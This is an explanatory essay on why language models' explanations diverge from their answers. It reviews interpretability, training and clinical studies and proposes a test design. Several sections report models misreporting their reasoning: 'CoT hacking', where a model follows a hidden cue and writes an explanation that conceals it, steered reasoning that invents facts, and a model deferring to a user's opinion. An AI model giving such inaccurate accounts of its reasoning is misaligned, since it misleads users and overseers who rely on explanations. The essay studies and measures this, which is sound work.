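Gemini 3 Pro called a student's mistake a "Major Error" and then deducted only 3 of the 14 points. Several things could cause a mismatch like this, and more than one may apply. The model might turn a single internal judgment into words and numbers through different processes, or it might have no access to how it reached the score. Training might have rewarded its explanations for something other than accuracy. It might have settled on an answer before writing the reasons, or started with an expectation too strong for the evidence to overturn.

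### Separate routes to each output

An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same text depending on the answer format. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had made two judgments or had expressed one judgment in two ways.

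They looked for the answer in the connections between a model's internal components, using five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and five tasks, such as judging grammar and rating reviews:

1. They wrote pairs of prompts that were equal in length but should receive different ratings.
2. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference in the probability-weighted average rating. The estimate multiplies the change in the sending component's activity between the two prompts by the gradient at the receiving component, which measures how sensitive the rating is to small changes there.
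3. They repeated the tracing with labels such as "Yes" and "No" in place of ratings.
4. They named the components that appeared in both tracings the Latent Evaluator, and those that appeared in only one the Task Formatters.

Of the 17 attention heads (components that move information between words) analyzed for Gemma-3-12B's grammar judgments, 3 were used for both ratings and labels, 9 only for ratings, and 5 only for labels.

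The tracing gives only estimates, so the researchers checked them by running each model on one prompt of a pair and setting the most important connections to their values from the other prompt. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, changing at most 200 connections this way recovered nearly all of the difference in rating, while changing random connections recovered almost none. Switching off the shared components left the models unable to rate. Doing so also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical knowledge questions from 78% to 48%, but switching off an equal number of random components lowered it to 20%. Gemma-3-12B was an exception. Its clinical score fell from 79% to 18% without the shared components, but only to 56% without random ones, so its judging and medical knowledge seem to rely on some of the same parts.

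In the most direct test, the researchers recorded the shared components' activity during a five-star rating, then inserted it while the same model processed a prompt that it would normally answer with "No". If both formats rely on the same judgment, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did so at least 99% of the time on four tasks and 66% of the time on the fifth. In the other four models, the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only 2 of 19 combinations of model and task, and fewer than 10% in 11 of the 19.

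Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to fragile Task Formatters, especially when several labels compete. In Gemma-3-27B, the transfer changed 97% of answers about sentence similarity, where one label dominated, but under 1% on a task with three competing labels. They acknowledge that the transfer may instead have failed because the shared components' activity was specific to the rating format. A narrower intervention lends some support to their explanation, since changing the activity along a single direction moved the output even on tasks where the full transfer usually failed. Still, the evidence that a judgment transfers freely between formats is consistently strong in only one of the five models.

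Transfers from a label to a rating usually raised the average rating but rarely changed the most likely rating. Similarly, an evidence edit can shift a grader's probabilities without changing its reported grade.

The study compared ratings with labels and did not examine explanations. If a model also produces explanations from the shared judgment, but by a separate route, an edit could change that judgment and either the explanation or the score might not reflect the change. Gemini's explanation might then have expressed its assessment of the trigonometry answer more fully than its score did. A tester could check this in an open model by inserting a mistake into a correct answer and measuring the internal judgment directly. If this account is right, the judgment should fall sharply even if the score barely moves.

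### Limited self-knowledge

A model may also be unable to report how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model from "features", units of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and followed the features that influenced the answer. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another retrieved the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together, the two pathways gave 95.

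When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its lookup of final digits resembles adding the ones, but it estimated the total instead of carrying the 1. The researchers also tested the lookup feature in the original model, using a journal citation in which predicting the year required the same addition. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

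Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its method of adding because that method produced the right numbers. Their tracing doesn't test this account, because they followed the computation behind "95" and not the one behind the explanation. Their method also gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

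In a diagnostic case from the same paper, the model's explanation was more accurate. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances and explained that her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. This showed that the diagnosis in the explanation had influenced the answer.

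These cases may differ in what a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a tool that finds, for each word, the internal activity that makes a model more likely to say that word now or later. This activity is a small part of the model's total internal activity. When it was suppressed, a model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The reportable part presumably includes a concept such as preeclampsia but not a lookup table for final digits.

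#### Predicting one's own answers

Models also misjudge what would change their answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to classify people or houses from two to four features. For heart disease, the features were age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each model then had to edit the case so that its answer would change. The researchers had already collected the model's answer for every combination of features, so they knew which edits would change its answer.

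Without further instructions, the models made edits that usually worked but were much larger than necessary. The edits by OpenAI's o3 changed its answer every time, but on the heart disease data they overshot the nearest successful edit by an average of half the span of the dataset. To turn a cheap house into an expensive one, o3 often chose the largest possible house with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, the models found a smallest successful edit only 15% of the time.

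The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations. Llama 3.3 70B's answers varied somewhat with the wording of the task, but 91% of its failed edits still failed under all 50 wordings they tried. Difficulty measuring the size of an edit wasn't always the problem either, since o3 never made a mistake when it had to pick the closest of four cases. They found no attempt by a DeepSeek-R1 model to predict its own answer in 30 samples of its reasoning. Telling the model to make that prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

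However, Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that models' own explanations helped predictors slightly more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage could come from a model having access to its own hidden thinking, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had a small advantage. The two studies are compatible, because an explanation can correctly say that blood pressure matters without identifying the reading at which the answer would change.

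#### The comparison with people

People also have trouble identifying what influenced their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Similarly, Qwen3-8B cited a show's popularity to explain a choice that depended heavily on the show's place in a list.

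Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only read about an experiment often guessed the reasons its participants gave. They concluded that participants were relying on common beliefs about what influences people rather than observing their own minds. Replies narrowed this claim. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that participants who experienced only one version of an experiment could hardly know what difference the other version would have made. Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report thoughts they are attending to, particularly if they report them at the time.

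If models' explanations also draw on common beliefs, they should respond to evidence that people consider important, whether or not the answer depends on it. Influences that people rarely think of, such as the order of a list, should change the answer but not the explanation.

### Training rewards

Developers train models to give correct answers and to write responses that people like. A grader can check an answer against a key but can't see what caused it, so a convincing explanation may score as well as an accurate one. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) examines how this could encourage misleading explanations. In its experiments, the reward system gives a particular answer a higher score, the prompt contains a cue pointing to that answer, and the instructions discourage using the cue. The model can earn the reward by following the cue and writing an explanation that hides it. The paper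 calls this "CoT hacking" (CoT stands for chain of thought).

Changing a model's rewards can change its explanations without much effect on its answers. When Wang and colleagues rewarded one judge only for correct verdicts and another for its reasons as well, the two reached similar accuracy, but the first cited specific evidence less than half as often as the second.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded explanations for being predictive. Their method has five steps:

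1. Create pairs of inputs, such as a question with a cue ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X") and the same question without it.
2. Have the model reason through and answer both.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the question with the cue and the first model's reasoning and answer. The simulator predicts the answer to the question without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
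5. Train the first model to produce the successful reasoning and avoid the unsuccessful.

The researchers measured how well the simulator could detect the cue's influence from the reasoning:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

A simulator that never reported any influence would score zero. Training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On pairs of sentences, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Training worked better than every prompt the researchers tried, including one that described the test to the model.

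The model still followed the cues after training. In one example, a woman had eaten the donut her husband was saving for breakfast, and the prompt included the user's opinion that this was not morally unacceptable. Before training, the model noted the opinion in its reasoning and gave an answer that matched it, but justified the answer by saying that taking the donut was a minor matter. After training, it argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before.

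The improvement was much smaller on ordinary variations of a question, such as asking about the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because its reasoning had become more informative. These were hard cases, since Hase and Potts had chosen variations on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer. They trained separately on cues and on ordinary variations because learning one did not help with the other.

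Training also helped little with cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favor of an option, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Both kinds of cue changed the model's answers about equally often. In diagnosis, a model trained to mention evidence for a disease might still leave out the absent symptom that ruled out another disease.

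A model might learn to mention cues without learning anything about its own decisions. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Introspective Coupling* by training a model on explanations that went out of date as its behavior changed. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether removing part of a prompt would change its answer, using correct statements about the original model. They penalized changes in the model's answers, but the answers still drifted somewhat. When the old and new behavior differed, the model's explanations matched its new behavior in 63% to 82% of cases, depending on the task. Without the penalty, the explanations fit the original model better than the trained one. Training can therefore tie explanations to a model's own behavior, but only under some conditions.

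There is less evidence that ordinary training makes explanations misleading. Mayne and colleagues' results from versions of the Olmo 3 model saved during training suggest that explanations may become more faithful in the later stages. On income predictions, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. If models had learned to hide socially sensitive reasons, changes in race or sex should also have made misleading explanations more common. The misleading explanations seemed to come more from trouble explaining how the models used relevant information than from a habit of concealing bias.

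If training causes the explanation and the answer to diverge, the explanation, rather than the answer, should fail to respond to embarrassing or forbidden evidence. Changing the rewards should then change the explanation but leave the answer about the same.

### Deciding before explaining

A model that explains after answering may write whatever supports the answer. Putting the reasoning first doesn't prevent this if the model has already decided. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would call an external tool. In some cases the classifier succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activity toward the opposite decision, the model's behavior changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning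 often justified the new decision.

In a similar experiment, Cox and colleagues steered models toward wrong answers to questions. Some of the reasoning contained invented facts that supported the wrong answer, and some contained true facts from which the answer didn't follow. Often the reasoning had both faults.

Reasoning can still be useful when the answer is predictable early. A model may reach the answer to an easy question immediately and then give correct reasons for it. Cox and colleagues think their classifier detected concepts relevant to the question, which were enough to determine the answer, rather than a separate record of the answer. A flip rate as low as 7% is consistent with the reasoning affecting the answer, although the steering may have been too weak in those cases.

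If a model's decision comes before its explanation, an evidence edit that changes the answer should also change the explanation, because there is a new answer to justify. The new explanation would support that answer but might not mention the edit. Editing the written reasoning should have little effect on the answer. Having the model write its explanation before its answer would not reliably help. In Siegel and colleagues' tests, explaining first improved the match between explanations and answers on one task but worsened it on two.

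### Expectations that outweigh the evidence

An answer can also stay the same because the model was nearly certain of it to begin with. If a model considers one disease 99 times as likely as the only alternative, a finding that is 16 times as likely under the alternative should lower the first disease's probability from 99% to about 86%, which leaves it ranked first. A good explanation should still describe the finding as strong evidence against that disease.

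This is a fault when the model's expectation is stronger than the facts justify, as may have happened when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked another disease above the correct rare one. But a strong expectation doesn't always prevent evidence from changing an answer, since the models Mo and colleagues tested mostly accepted trial results about mustard gas.

A tester could separate this cause from the others by changing the expectation directly. The tester might describe the disease as common in the patient's region in one version of the notes and rare in another, keeping the findings the same. If a strong expectation is preventing the answer from changing, weakening it should let the same finding change the top diagnosis, while the explanation should still describe the finding the same way. If the model never used the finding, the finding would not change the diagnosis in either version.

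### Which causes have experiments shown?

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested cited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The expert's opinion may have had no effect on the process that produced the explanations, or it may have affected that process without being mentioned.

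Eftekharizadeh therefore altered the internal activity that represented the expert's choice while the models were explaining, to test whether the explanations used that opinion. In the strongest case, this had a larger effect than a random alteration with similar geometry. But repeating the whole procedure with the experts' choices scrambled, so that the altered activity no longer represented the real choice, still produced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect had come from disturbing the model rather than from the opinion. The paper concludes that a link between the opinion and the explanation was "not established" in the three main models, which is different from showing that there was none. A fourth model passed one test, but the alterations being compared differed in size.

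The same caution applies to a test of a model's internal activity by Guo and colleagues. They used two prompts that contained the same hint but led to different behavior, and transferred activity between them one layer and word at a time. Transfers that changed the answer also tended to change the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. That suggests that a shared process produces both, but a transfer at an important word might change each for unrelated reasons. In the model trained without the penalty on changed answers, the correlation was still 0.53.

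The evidence from intervention is strongest for training. When researchers changed what they rewarded, the explanations changed while the answers stayed much the same. These experiments show that training can cause or reduce a mismatch between explanations and answers, but not how much of the mismatch in today's models it causes. Steering experiments show that an early decision can produce both an answer and a justification for it, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

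Interventions also support separate routes for ratings and labels, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, but extending this to explanations is an inference. Experiments have confirmed the errors attributed to limited self-knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add numbers in the way it described, and the edits that models proposed often failed to change their answers. It is a further inference that models make these errors because they lack access to their own processing. The role of strong expectations is the least tested, and the case for it rests on Bayes' rule and the kinds of mistakes that models make.

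## Which should be measured, and how should the test be built?

Whatever causes a model's explanations and answers to diverge, a tester has to decide what to measure. There are good reasons to measure the answers, the explanations, and the link between them.

People act on a model's answers. A patient gets treatment for the diagnosis at the top of the list, and a student's grade depends on the score, not the comments. Answers are also easier to test, because Bayes' rule provides a standard for how far they should move and nobody has to interpret text. But a test of answers covers only the edits the tester thought of. It also can't distinguish a model that weighs a family history sensibly from one that matches the disease's name if both respond to the edit in the same way.

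The argument for measuring explanations is that people read and act on them. *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2026 paper on clinical questions, points out that users may take an explanation as evidence that the model has made a valid clinical inference. People also need to know the reasons for a decision in order to contest it. If a lender refuses a loan because of a debt that isn't the applicant's, the applicant can correct the mistake only if the lender mentions the debt. However, an explanation can cite the right evidence without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

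The link between a model's answer and its explanation is worth measuring because people rely on explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a clinician may use an explanation to judge whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to find the cause of an error. An inaccurate explanation would mislead both of them, even if the answer and the explanation each looked reasonable. But a close link doesn't make a model good. If a model diagnoses asthma because the patient hasn't traveled, and says so, the explanation is faithful even though the reasoning is wrong.

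### How explanations affect readers

Two medical experiments suggest that explanations affect readers separately from the answers they accompany, so measuring answers alone may not be enough.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan, which gave 2,020 assessments. One group had no AI help. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

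| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than with the list. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. With 20 cases, one case changes a radiologist's accuracy by 5 points, so GPT-4's one extra correct diagnosis could explain much of the 7.2-point difference. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct.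 It was not significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, although this also removed cases where the format could have mattered most.

How often the radiologists followed GPT-4 offers some support for measuring answers. When its diagnosis was right, they gave the same diagnosis 75% to 94% of the time, and the correctness of the explanation made only a modest difference. When its diagnosis was wrong, they repeated it 25% to 31% of the time if they had seen a single diagnosis, with or without the reasoning. If they had seen the list of five, they repeated GPT-4's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The percentages for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, and GPT-4 did not always get the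 same cases wrong across formats.

The other experiment separates the explanation from the answer more cleanly. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. An image model made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, wrote explanations for them. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or GPT-4V's explanation. Half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first.

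The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 moles were harmless or melanoma, a skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each of 12 images, without a list of options.

| Change in accuracy with AI help | Prediction only | Prediction with GPT-4V's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, all images | +4.8 points | +7.7 points |
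| Lay people, AI right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Lay people, AI wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Physicians, first diagnosis | +25.8 points | +17.7 points |

Lay people gained 4.8 points from the added explanation when the AI was right and lost 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same size, the explanations would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. In one case, the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a real warning sign for melanoma. That would sound convincing to someone without medical training.

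The physicians' apparent loss of 8.1 points from the explanations was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. But without help, the physicians had named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much. The 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often, which is better evidence for the role of expertise. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

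Explanations can help specialists too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Accuracy rose for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

The three studies show that explanations can change readers' decisions, which is a reason to test the explanations. None of the studies tested whether the explanations were faithful, and an explanation that improves readers' decisions may still misreport the model's reasons.

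### Faithfulness criteria that disagree

A tester who chooses to measure the link still has to choose a criterion. Correlational tests and tests of prediction are two options for written explanations. Shanklin and colleagues examine criteria for simpler explanations, which either give each feature of the input an importance score or just name the most important features. Three of these criteria are widely used:

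- **Infidelity** tests whether the importance scores predict what happens when the input changes. It is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the model's score, so lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** tests whether the named features are enough to support the answer. It is the model's score for the full input minus its score for the named features alone, so lower is better.
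- **Comprehensiveness** tests whether the answer depends on the named features. It is the model's score for the full input minus its score without those features, so higher is better.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which a different explanation scores best on each criterion. A model gives its answer a score of 20 when four features are present. Removing only the first feature lowers the score by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2, and only the fourth by 1. The score is 1 with only the first two features, 7 with only the second and third, 6 with only the last two, and 5 with only the first and fourth. Explanations X, Y and Z each name the two features they rank as most important.

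| Explanation | Importance of features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Y | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Z | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

X perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature, so it has the best infidelity score. But its two features alone produce almost none of the model's score, which gives it the worst sufficiency. Y scores better than Z on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. The example shows that the criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

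Suppose that the hospital patient's scan and chest pain are each enough to make the model diagnose an infarct. An explanation that cites only the scan does well on sufficiency, because the model makes the diagnosis from the scan alone, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model still makes it from the pain when the scan is removed.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither result is a measurement error. "Because of the scan" could mean that the scan was enough for the diagnosis or that the diagnosis depended on it, and the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which. They recommend choosing a criterion based on what the explanation is for.

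### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law requires a lender that refuses an application to send the applicant a notice with the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. A notice therefore has to be faithful as well as plausible. The law is meant partly to discourage discrimination, which a lender could hide by giving a harmless reason for a decision based on race. It is also meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances.

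These rules narrow the choice of criterion. Lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so infidelity would test numbers that the notice doesn't include. Lenders do have to explain why they refused the application instead of approving it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this requirement favors comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, as one method suggested in the official interpretation does.

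They apply this reasoning to a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It replaces the applicant's factors with those of an approved applicant, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect. The factors with the largest averages become the stated reasons. The approved applicant can be someone who barely qualified, but the researchers' own example used a much stronger applicant.

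Factors that act together cause a harder problem. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so the notice would name these two:

| Factor | Share under the procedure | Effect of correcting this factor alone | In a two-reason notice? |
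|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | No |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 | No |

If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than correcting either factor the notice lists. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it would omit both factors when an applicant has two that can each trigger the same penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing. The law's purposes rule out some ways of ranking factors but don't fully determine which one to use.

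The same approach could guide a test of diagnostic explanations. A doctor deciding which finding to recheck needs to know which one would change the diagnosis if it were wrong, while a doctor justifying a treatment to an insurer needs a set of findings sufficient to support it.

### Building the test

Testers can use the same set of edits to test answers, explanations and the link between them. The steps below are in the order testers would need to take them.

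#### 1. Fix the expected result of each edit

Before running the model, the tester should write down which diagnosis each edit should favor and whether the explanation should change. Otherwise, almost any response can seem reasonable afterward. The tester should also note whether each edit removes a finding or reverses it, because the correct response is different in each case.

For *MamaBench* (2026), a test of diagnosis in mothers and children, experts wrote pairs of cases that differ in as few details as possible but have different correct diagnoses. A model shows "diagnostic fixation" if it gets the original case right and then gives the same diagnosis for the edited one. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) specifies in advance which way each edit, such as raising the severity of a problem, should move the model's decision. It reports how often the decision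 moves that way and, separately, how often the model's explanation acknowledges the edited factor.

#### 2. Add control edits

Deleting a finding also changes the length and wording of the notes, and a model may respond to those changes instead. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% does not by itself show gender bias.

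They recommend paraphrases that change about the same share of the text as the edit being tested. When they applied such controls to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affected medical models, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. They also used the method to find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so it can still detect real effects.

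Experts should also confirm that a control edit is harmless. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how models decide what care patients need, clinicians judged both versions of each case. Changes to gender or tone that were meant to be neutral altered the clinicians' majority verdict in about 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit. The researchers removed those cases before measuring the models' sensitivity to wording.

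#### 3. Rerun the same inputs

A control edit measures sensitivity to wording, but some answers change even when the wording doesn't. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases and compared every pair of runs. The agent's decisions differed in an average of 8.7% of comparisons, ranging from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average rate of disagreement ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

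A stable average can hide changes in individual results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning an AI judge moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of individual prompts. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always prevent such changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that, at that setting, Claude Haiku changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

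Reruns can't replace control edits. For one small Llama model in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), rewording the prompt caused about 58 times as much variation as rerunning it.

The tester should rerun the edited notes as well as the originals. Suppose a model ranks infarction first in half of its runs on the original notes and in every run on the edited ones. Two runs on the original notes will disagree half the time, and so will one run on each version. The flip rate would suggest that the edit did nothing, but rerunning the edited notes would show that the model had become consistent.

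#### 4. Record probabilities as well as ranks

Flip rates miss shifts that don't change the top answer. Yang and colleagues found that measures comparing the probabilities for each case were far better at detecting effects. The direction of each change matters too, because a measure of size alone counts a shift toward the wrong diagnosis as sensitivity to evidence.

#### 5. Score the explanations without seeing the answers

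A scorer who knows that the answer changed may search the explanation harder for a reason, or read one into a vague sentence. The scorer should get the explanations in random order, without the ranked lists or any sentence that states the diagnosis. This won't hide the answer completely, since the remaining argument often reveals it. The scorer records whether each explanation mentions the edited finding and which diagnosis the finding is used to support. A second scorer should check a sample, especially if the first is a language model.

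#### 6. Report all four outcomes

The final report should give the number of cases with each of the four outcomes. It should give the same counts for the control edits and the reruns, because some cases will have each outcome by chance.

### A worked example

Suppose that a tester has 1,000 sets of hospital notes that mention chest pain, and records whether a model ranks infarction first. The explanation counts as changed if the scorer records a different mention or direction for the pain. These are invented results:

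| Comparison with the original run | Both change | Only the answer changes | Only the explanation changes | Neither changes | All answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same notes, run again | 30 | 50 | 70 | 850 | 8% |
| Notes reworded | 35 | 55 | 75 | 835 | 9% |
| Pain deleted | 70 | 50 | 330 | 550 | 12% |

Deleting the mention of pain from the notes changed 12% of the answers, but 8% changed even when the notes stayed the same. If reruns of the edited notes also differ 8% of the time, the edit accounts for only about 4 percentage points. Rewording might explain one of those points, leaving about 3 for the loss of the finding itself. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error on the 4 points is about ±2.6 points. With 100 cases, it would be about ±8, too large to distinguish the effect from chance.

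The 4 points don't measure how much the model's probabilities moved. For a decision with two possible outcomes, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

Expected flip rate = average flip rate when each version is rerun + average of (change in the probability of the decision)²

Because the change is squared, a shift of 10 percentage points in every case would add only 1 point to the flip rate. The extra 4 points in the example could come from 40 cases in which infarction went from always ranking first to never ranking first, or from 160 cases in which its chance of ranking first fell from 75% to 25%.

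Counting the direction of the changes would help separate these possibilities. Random changes should go in each direction about equally often. If 40 cases reversed completely, infarction should lose first place in about 80 cases and gain it in about 40. If 160 cases shifted by half, the split should be about 100 to 20. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing such splits with McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain.

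Unlike the flip rate, the table also shows whether the explanation changed. The answer changed without the explanation in 50 cases, the same number as in the reruns, so there is no sign that deleting the pain caused unreported changes. The largest effect was that the explanation changed without the answer in 330 cases, compared with 70 in the reruns. The tester should check the probabilities in those cases to see whether the model had used the pain or only cited it.
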